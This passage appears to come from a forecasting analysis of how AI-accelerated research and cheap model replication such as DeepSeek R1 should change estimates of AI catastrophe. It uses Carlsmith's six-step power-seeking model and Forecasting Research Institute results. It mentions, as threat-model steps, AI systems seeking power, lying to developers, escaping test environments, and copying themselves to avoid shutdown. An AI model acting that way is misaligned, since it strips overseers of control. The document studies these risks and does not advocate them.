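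Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. On this view, an agent could make real contributions to frontier research and still hardly change its long-run pace. The important question is how much higher each new model can reach, which a single test can't measure.

Some of the largest recent advances apparently owed little to help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes the company's statement that the people who made the model's advance had no significant help from the AI available at the time. Anthropic admitted that it could not substantiate this publicly. The analysis adds that more training compute was another likely cause. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report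 did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence and partly because the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures into one test. The loop sustains itself if the product of three responses is greater than 1:

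(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

They used r = 1 for the return to research and measured capability with Epoch's index, on which multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The remaining term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point of capability has to make research at least about 15% more productive.

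They checked this against Claude's recent history. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in a survey. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or 9% per point, below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that research as a whole gains less than the engineers do. On the other hand, they expect the return per point to keep rising as AI learns to do more of the work.

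The 15% threshold depends on r. If r were 2, which the faster measurements of progress would allow, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% would exceed it. If r were 0.7, the threshold would be 22%. The result is therefore moderate evidence that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, and Cunningham and colleagues present it as a rough calculation.

METR published stronger evidence of acceleration on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR attributed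 perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called that figure uncertain.

This is compatible with what Anthropic said in August. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it raised the pace from about 1.2 to 1.9 times the old rate, a factor of about 1.6. But improvement in methods must have accelerated by more than the overall figure. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute, and that half continued at its old pace, the other half would have had to speed up 2.8-fold.

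Anthropic's staff also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If labour makes up a third of research costs, a 12-fold gain would make research 2.3 times as fast, and a sixfold gain would make it 1.8 times as fast. These numbers are close to METR's 1.9, but the productivity figures came from informal polls, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

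A doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, so the year doesn't show what AI research could do with a fixed stock of chips. So far, a large one-time gain from coding agents would look the same as the first stage of an intelligence explosion. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

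Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic chose what to redact, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that details of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second would apply to any honest report on a working feedback loop.

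In August 2025 METR published a survey that asked how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. AI experts gave a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. One company's pace has now nearly doubled by a related measure, three years before that deadline, though this is still short of a tripling across the industry.

### How much weight R1 deserves

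METR's findings are now far stronger evidence than R1 about whether software-driven acceleration is coming. They concern the relevant quantity, AI's effect on the pace of AI research, and they come from a company at the frontier. Human researchers produced R1, mostly by repeating an advance that OpenAI had already made.

A likelihood ratio can express the difference. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thought in January 2025 that there was a 30% chance of self-sustaining acceleration within several years. V3's low cost should hardly have changed that estimate, since it was in line with the ordinary trend. R1-Zero might have been 1.1 or 1.2 times as likely in a world where many discoveries could still be made with few resources, which would raise the 30% to between 32% and 34%. A ratio of 2 for METR's report would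 raise it to 46%. These ratios are judgements, and someone who distrusts the redacted report might use 1.5 for it, but it is hard to interpret R1 in a way that justifies a ratio close to 1.5 or 2.

R1 showed that a follower could catch up using published methods and modest budgets, whereas acceleration has appeared at a leading developer, Anthropic. The models that speed up Anthropic's research are unreleased, so followers cannot use them or learn from their outputs. If the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research grows stronger, it may at first widen the leaders' advantage, even while older capabilities continue to spread.

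A future efficiency shock could be much better evidence than R1 was, but its developer would have to disclose how much compute and labour went into the research as well as the final run, and how much of the work AI had done. If AI made the main discoveries on a small research budget and the efficiency gain was well beyond the trend, that would be a strong sign that r is above 1 and that chips are not the bottleneck.

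## Which effects should change a catastrophe estimate

METR's report is a reason to think software-driven acceleration is more likely. To update a catastrophe estimate, a forecaster also has to judge how much more dangerous the world would be if AI research sped itself up. Wider access to models and weaker oversight require the same kind of judgment. Each of these effects can change a catastrophe estimate only by changing one of the numbers that went into it.

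### Estimating the risk of losing control

Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy divided one route to catastrophe into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The AI systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

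| Step | Probability | How an efficiency shock might affect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | It might happen sooner |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Hardly at all |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | Outsiders could do more safety research |
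| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | More developers, some of them careless, could build such systems |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Defenders would have better tools, but so would the systems they face |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Not at all |

The estimate is the product of the six:

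0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%

Carlsmith was not confident in these numbers. His most optimistic inputs gave a result of about 1%, and his most pessimistic gave about 40%. His central figure varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A change of half a percentage point is tiny by comparison, but it can still be worth working out, because forecasters whose risk estimates differ tenfold may agree about which step R1 affects.

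Arrival dates mostly affect the first step, so a forecaster can set timelines aside by leaving that number at 65%. The forecaster could instead assume that the systems arrive and multiply the other five numbers, which gives 7.9%.

Most of the remaining steps concern the most advanced systems, and a cheap copy of an existing model provides little evidence about those. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a list of separate claims. R1's price is irrelevant to one of these, the claim that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

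Step 4 is the main exception. Carlsmith expects the number of developers able to build such systems to grow unless someone prevents it. Even if most are careful, some will be overconfident, more focused on profit or beyond the reach of regulators. Careless developers may also pull ahead, which adds to the pressure to race. But he warns that the same reasoning applies to many industries. For example, drug companies compete fiercely, yet regulation and legal liability have kept their safety standards from collapsing.

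Suppose, for illustration, that cheap replication raised step 4 from 65% to 70%. The whole estimate would rise from 5.1% to 5.5%. Each additional developer adds less risk if developers tend to fail for the same reasons. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of losing control of a system and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%. If they all use the same method and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance stays at 5%. R1 increased the number of developers who could train reasoning models, but it also gave them a common method, so their technical failures may be closely related, though their levels of caution will vary more.

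### Estimating the risk of misuse

For misuse, a rate is more convenient than a chain of steps, since many people could attempt an attack and could do so in any year. Let n be the number of actors who can get and use a dangerous enough model, h the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year, and t the number of years. If the actors behave independently and the rate stays constant, then

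P(M) = 1 − exp(−n × h × t)

Nobody has measured n or h, so the table uses invented inputs.

| Case | n | h | t | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Access six months earlier | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 5.5 years | 5.4% |
| Better defences | 1,000 | 0.000005 | 5 years | 2.5% |
| Twice as many actors | 2,000 | 0.00001 | 5 years | 9.5% |

Getting the model six months earlier adds about half a percentage point to the estimate, while defences that halve h remove nearly two and a half points. On these numbers, if R1 persuaded a forecaster that open copies would follow closed models after six months instead of twelve, that alone would justify only a small increase.

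Earlier access matters more if it comes before the defences are ready. Suppose each actor is five times as dangerous until a fixed date when the defences start to work. The chance of catastrophe over the five years is 6.8% if attackers get the model six months before that date, and 9.1% if they get it a year before. The extra six months now add 2.3 points instead of half a point, because all of that time falls in the dangerous period. A forecaster who expects governments to prepare only after an attack should therefore worry more about short lags than one who expects them to prepare in advance.

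The formula also shows why the number of downloads is a poor guide to risk. A thousand people with a yearly chance of 0.00001 each add as much risk as ten people with a chance of 0.001 each, and a million harmless users add none. The added risk depends on whether a release reaches people who would attack and had no equally good model already. Once one dangerous open model is available, another of the same ability reaches few such people.

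For R1, n was probably close to zero, since its hacking scores were low and nobody has shown that it could give decisive help with a weapon. It therefore contributed almost nothing directly to catastrophic misuse. It matters to the estimate mainly as evidence of how quickly more dangerous models will spread.

### Estimating the effect of acceleration

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that software-driven acceleration is possible. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 8% if it is not. These numbers are also invented. Her overall estimate is

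0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 8% = 11.6%

Evidence about acceleration changes the 30% probability assigned to it. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 for R1-Zero alone raises the overall estimate to 11.8%, and a ratio of 2 for METR's report alone raises it to 13.5%.

Even if this forecaster were certain that acceleration was possible, her estimate would rise only to 20%. How much she should revise it depends on the 12-point gap between her two conditional estimates. If she had put the risk at 10% with acceleration and 8% without it, METR's report would add 0.3 points. Two people can therefore agree completely about the evidence for acceleration and still be right to revise their catastrophe estimates by very different amounts.

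The gap is large partly because acceleration leaves less time to learn from mistakes. Carlsmith expects that weaker systems will often reveal a problem first, for instance by lying to their developers or breaking out of a test environment. If much more capable systems follow within months, researchers and governments have little time to react. But he argues that catastrophe doesn't require rapid progress. Developers may find superficial fixes that hide a fault, or keep using systems they know to be unreliable because their competitors do. The lower figure in the example is therefore 8% rather than zero.

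### Estimating the effect of weaker oversight

Oversight matters to an estimate only to the extent that the forecaster was counting on it. Let a be the chance that oversight works, w the risk if it works and v the risk if it does not:

P(catastrophe) = a × w + (1 − a) × v

An efficiency shock can give a forecaster who is already more worried less reason to raise their estimate. In another example with invented numbers, two forecasters both put the risk at 5% if oversight works and 10% if it does not. The optimist thinks oversight has a 60% chance of working, so her estimate is 7%. The pessimist gives it 10%, so his is 9.5%. If cheaper training cuts both chances by a third, her estimate rises by one point to 8%, while his rises by less than 0.2 points.

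Carlsmith is closer to the pessimist. He lists regulation and legal liability among the things that might stop developers from using dangerous systems, but he was gloomy about international coordination, which he compared with the problem of climate change. The erosion of compute thresholds should therefore hardly affect an estimate like his. It should matter most to someone who had expected a lasting international limit on training, and less to someone who was relying on checks on DNA orders.

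### Discounting what was already expected

The calculations so far treat the news as if it were all new, but some forecasters had expected a cheap copy of o1. Let s be the probability that a forecaster gave it beforehand, P₁ her estimate of catastrophe if it appears, and P₀ her estimate if it does not. When it appears, her estimate should change by

(1 − s) × (P₁ − P₀)

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 13% with the release (P₁) and 10% without it (P₀). Someone who had thought the release 80% likely should raise their estimate by 0.6 points, and someone who had thought it 10% likely should raise theirs by 2.7 points. Both end up at 13%, because both now know the release happened.

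In January 2025 there were good reasons to think a cheap copy was likely. Pilz and colleagues report that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its cost two years earlier, a fall of about 3.2× a year. V3 had also come out almost four weeks before R1. Mowshowitz thought V3 was the main reason to revise views of the American lead, so people who had followed it in December had less to learn from R1 in January.

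By the same formula, if no cheap copy had appeared, the forecaster who thought it 80% likely should have lowered her estimate by 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 points. To be consistent, a forecaster who raises her estimate after every impressive release should also lower it when an expected one fails to appear. If her estimate only ever rises, she either started too low or is ignoring the times when expected releases didn't appear.

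Probability theory also limits how much an expected event can change an estimate. Someone whose estimate is 5% can't consistently see more than a 25% chance that new evidence will soon raise her estimate to 20%, because then it should already be above 5%. So quadrupling an estimate because of R1 would make sense only for someone who had thought such a release fairly unlikely.

### Counting each effect once

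Forecasters can easily count earlier arrival twice. If cheaper training makes Carlsmith's advanced systems more likely to exist by 2070, that effect belongs in his first step. Raising that step from 65% to 75% gives an overall estimate of 5.9%. A forecaster who then raises the estimate further because "dangerous systems will come sooner" has counted the same effect again. In the misuse formula, earlier access lengthens t. It justifies raising h as well only if it gives attackers time before defences are ready.

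The acceleration example has the same problem. Part of the gap between 20% and 8% may exist only because faster progress brings more of the dangerous period before the forecaster's chosen date. If this timing effect accounts for 5 of the 12 points, the remaining gap is 7 points, and METR's report adds 1.1 points instead of 1.9.

A forecaster might also double-count effects that have a common cause. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model with too little compute to attract a regulator's attention and publishes it, and a terrorist group uses it to make a weapon. The forecaster might count this catastrophe once under access and again under oversight. She is less likely to do so if she estimates the total risk in each possible world and weights it by that world's probability. She might put the risk at 12% in a world where followers copy dangerous systems quickly and at 10% in one where they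 copy slowly, with each figure allowing for access, oversight and defences together. If she thinks fast copying is 60% likely, her estimate is 11.2%. Evidence for fast copying with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the 60% to 69% and her estimate to 11.4%.

Ignoring a common cause can also make an estimate too low. Carlsmith warns that people may fail to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies and governments cooperate badly. If they do, step 4 has a 90% chance of happening and step 5 a 60% chance. If they cooperate well, the chances are 40% and 20%. The averages match the 65% and 40% in Carlsmith's table, which multiply to 26%. But the chance that both steps happen is 31%, because if step 4 has happened, cooperation is probably bad. Allowing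 for this raises the overall estimate from 5.1% to 6.1%. If an efficiency shock makes cooperation harder, it should raise the probabilities of both steps.

### Effects that lower the risk

Cheap, capable models also help people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In the misuse formula, wider access raises n and better defences lower h. If n rises from 1,000 to 1,500, defenders have to cut h by a third to keep the risk at 4.9%. That seems achievable for common software flaws but much harder for engineered pathogens, which are the deadlier threat. A single release could therefore lead to fewer successful cyberattacks and still raise the chance of a catastrophe.

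Defenders also affect the risk of losing control of AI. Carlsmith points out that an AI system seeking power would face better methods of detection and resistance than exist today, including some that use AI people had managed to control. Its success would depend on that opposition as much as on its own ability. Suppose the spread of AI raised step 4 from 65% to 70% but lowered step 5 from 40% to 37%. The estimate would stay at 5.1%. Nobody knows whether the real changes would be similar in size, but a forecaster who considers only the first will conclude that spread is harmful.

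Another benefit is wider safety research. University researchers can examine an open model's parameters, retrain it and run tests that a company's service would not allow. They can also read all of R1's reasoning, which Mowshowitz found more useful than its answers. Cheaper training, unlike open weights alone, lets researchers train several versions of a model to see which training choice causes a fault. R1's reinforcement-learning stage cost $294,000, which a large research grant could cover.

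If this work lowered step 3 from 40% to a hypothetical 38%, Carlsmith's estimate would fall to 4.9%. How much the work helps depends on whether lessons from an open model apply to the leading closed ones. Faults in a training method that everyone uses probably appear in both, but a danger that appears only in more capable systems will not show up in a model six to eight months behind. Some of the same experiments would help people with worse intentions.

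Finally, many competing systems might prevent any one AI, company or government from dominating the rest. This would reduce the risk from a single system that escapes, or from a small group that uses AI to seize power. But rivals' ability to copy a leader's models doesn't guarantee this outcome. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader might keep its position through economies of scale or a large user base even after rivals had matched its models.

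A balance between AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Carlsmith observes that no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in it. Humans could likewise lose power to many competing AI systems. Mowshowitz argues that spreading power helps humans only while they are the most capable actors, and helps the AIs after that. If he is right, wide access to AI could lower the risk for some years and raise it later. R1 did not take the lead, so any such benefit from it was small.

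### What changes forecasters' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested what kinds of evidence would change people's estimates. In a tournament it ran in 2022, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and neither group persuaded the other.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks, the participants read about the subject, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute released the results in March 2024, with a summary in the forum post *Results from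 an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024).

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

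The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas, and the participants also considered some that AI experts had suggested in the institute's Conditional Trees project. The researchers chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. The table gives the medians for some of the questions, two of which are close to the issues R1 raised.

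| Event by 2030, with the study's label where quoted | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast AI efficiency gains" | 15% | 32% | 23% | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |
| "AI writes AI" | 10% | 30% | 21% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| "AI regulation" | 36% | 18% | 28% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
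| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| Most experts who study the problem closely accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 24% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The concerned group's estimate would be nine percentage points higher with fast efficiency gains than without them, while the sceptics' would be only 0.2 points higher. But the sceptics would react more strongly in relative terms: their odds of catastrophe would be about three times as high with fast gains as without them, compared with 1.6 times for the concerned group. A change in percentage points is therefore hard to interpret without the starting estimate, including when people describe how far R1 moved them.

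These figures shouldn't be applied directly to R1. The participants gave fast efficiency gains a chance of only 2% to 15%, so they were probably imagining something more unusual than a model close to the existing trend. Rosenberg and colleagues also think most participants were describing the whole world in which the event happened, not the effect of the event alone. Advanced AI probably arrives sooner in a world with very fast efficiency gains, so the nine points include the effect on timelines.

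The study also ranked the 37 questions by how much each answer was expected to change a forecast, allowing for how likely the event was. For the median concerned participant, "AI writes AI" ranked 12th and "Fast AI efficiency gains" ranked 29th. For the median sceptic, they ranked 7th and 20th. Each group had 11 people, so many of the differences in rank could be due to chance. Still, both groups expected to learn more from AI's contribution to building AI than from efficiency, which is consistent with METR's report deserving more weight.

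Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them cited the growing response from governments and the public as a reason. One went from 21% to 18% because at least the European Union and the United States seemed likely to adopt rules that reduced the risk. If this participant had made no other allowance for regulation, the erosion of compute thresholds could justify adding back at most three points. The true amount would be smaller, since the European rules don't rely on compute alone.

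The groups' longer forecasts show how much a fixed date can affect an estimate. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would do grave harm, including extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about timing, though the thousand-year question also covered milder disasters. If a sceptic's estimate for 2100 rose after R1, she might have changed her mind only about when the harm would happen.

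For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Updating on peers' views is reasonable if those peers know something new, but it creates another way to count evidence twice. Suppose a safety researcher raises her estimate because of R1, then raises it again because her colleagues have raised theirs. If they were reacting to the same release, their higher estimates add little evidence unless they noticed something she had missed.

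Quick answers to such questions can also be unstable. One pair of questions concerned two incidents before 2030 in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 37% if this happened. In the longer version it was 17%, below the 23% they gave if it didn't happen. Perhaps they had thought more about how governments would respond. The wording may also have differed between versions, but the 20-point difference is far larger than any plausible effect of R1.

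### Forecasts before and after R1

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of R1 or Kimi K3. Carlsmith's revision and both of the institute's studies came before January 2025. Mowshowitz wrote within days of R1's release, but he gave no probability.

Comparing estimates from before and after the release would not isolate its effect either. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rules on the day R1 came out, and Mowshowitz was expecting OpenAI's next reasoning models within weeks. K3 appeared in the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A forecaster whose estimate changed in either month could have been reacting to any of these events. The 2023 study had the same problem, because some participants revised their forecasts after seeing the public reaction to GPT-4, not because of anything they had heard from the other side.

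It would work better to ask forecasters before the next release. They could give one estimate of catastrophic risk for a world where an open-weight model comes within six months of the frontier at a tenth of the expected cost, and another for a world where none does. They would also have to estimate how likely such a release is. The instructions should state that the most advanced systems arrive on the same date in both worlds, since otherwise most forecasters will probably include the effect of earlier arrival.
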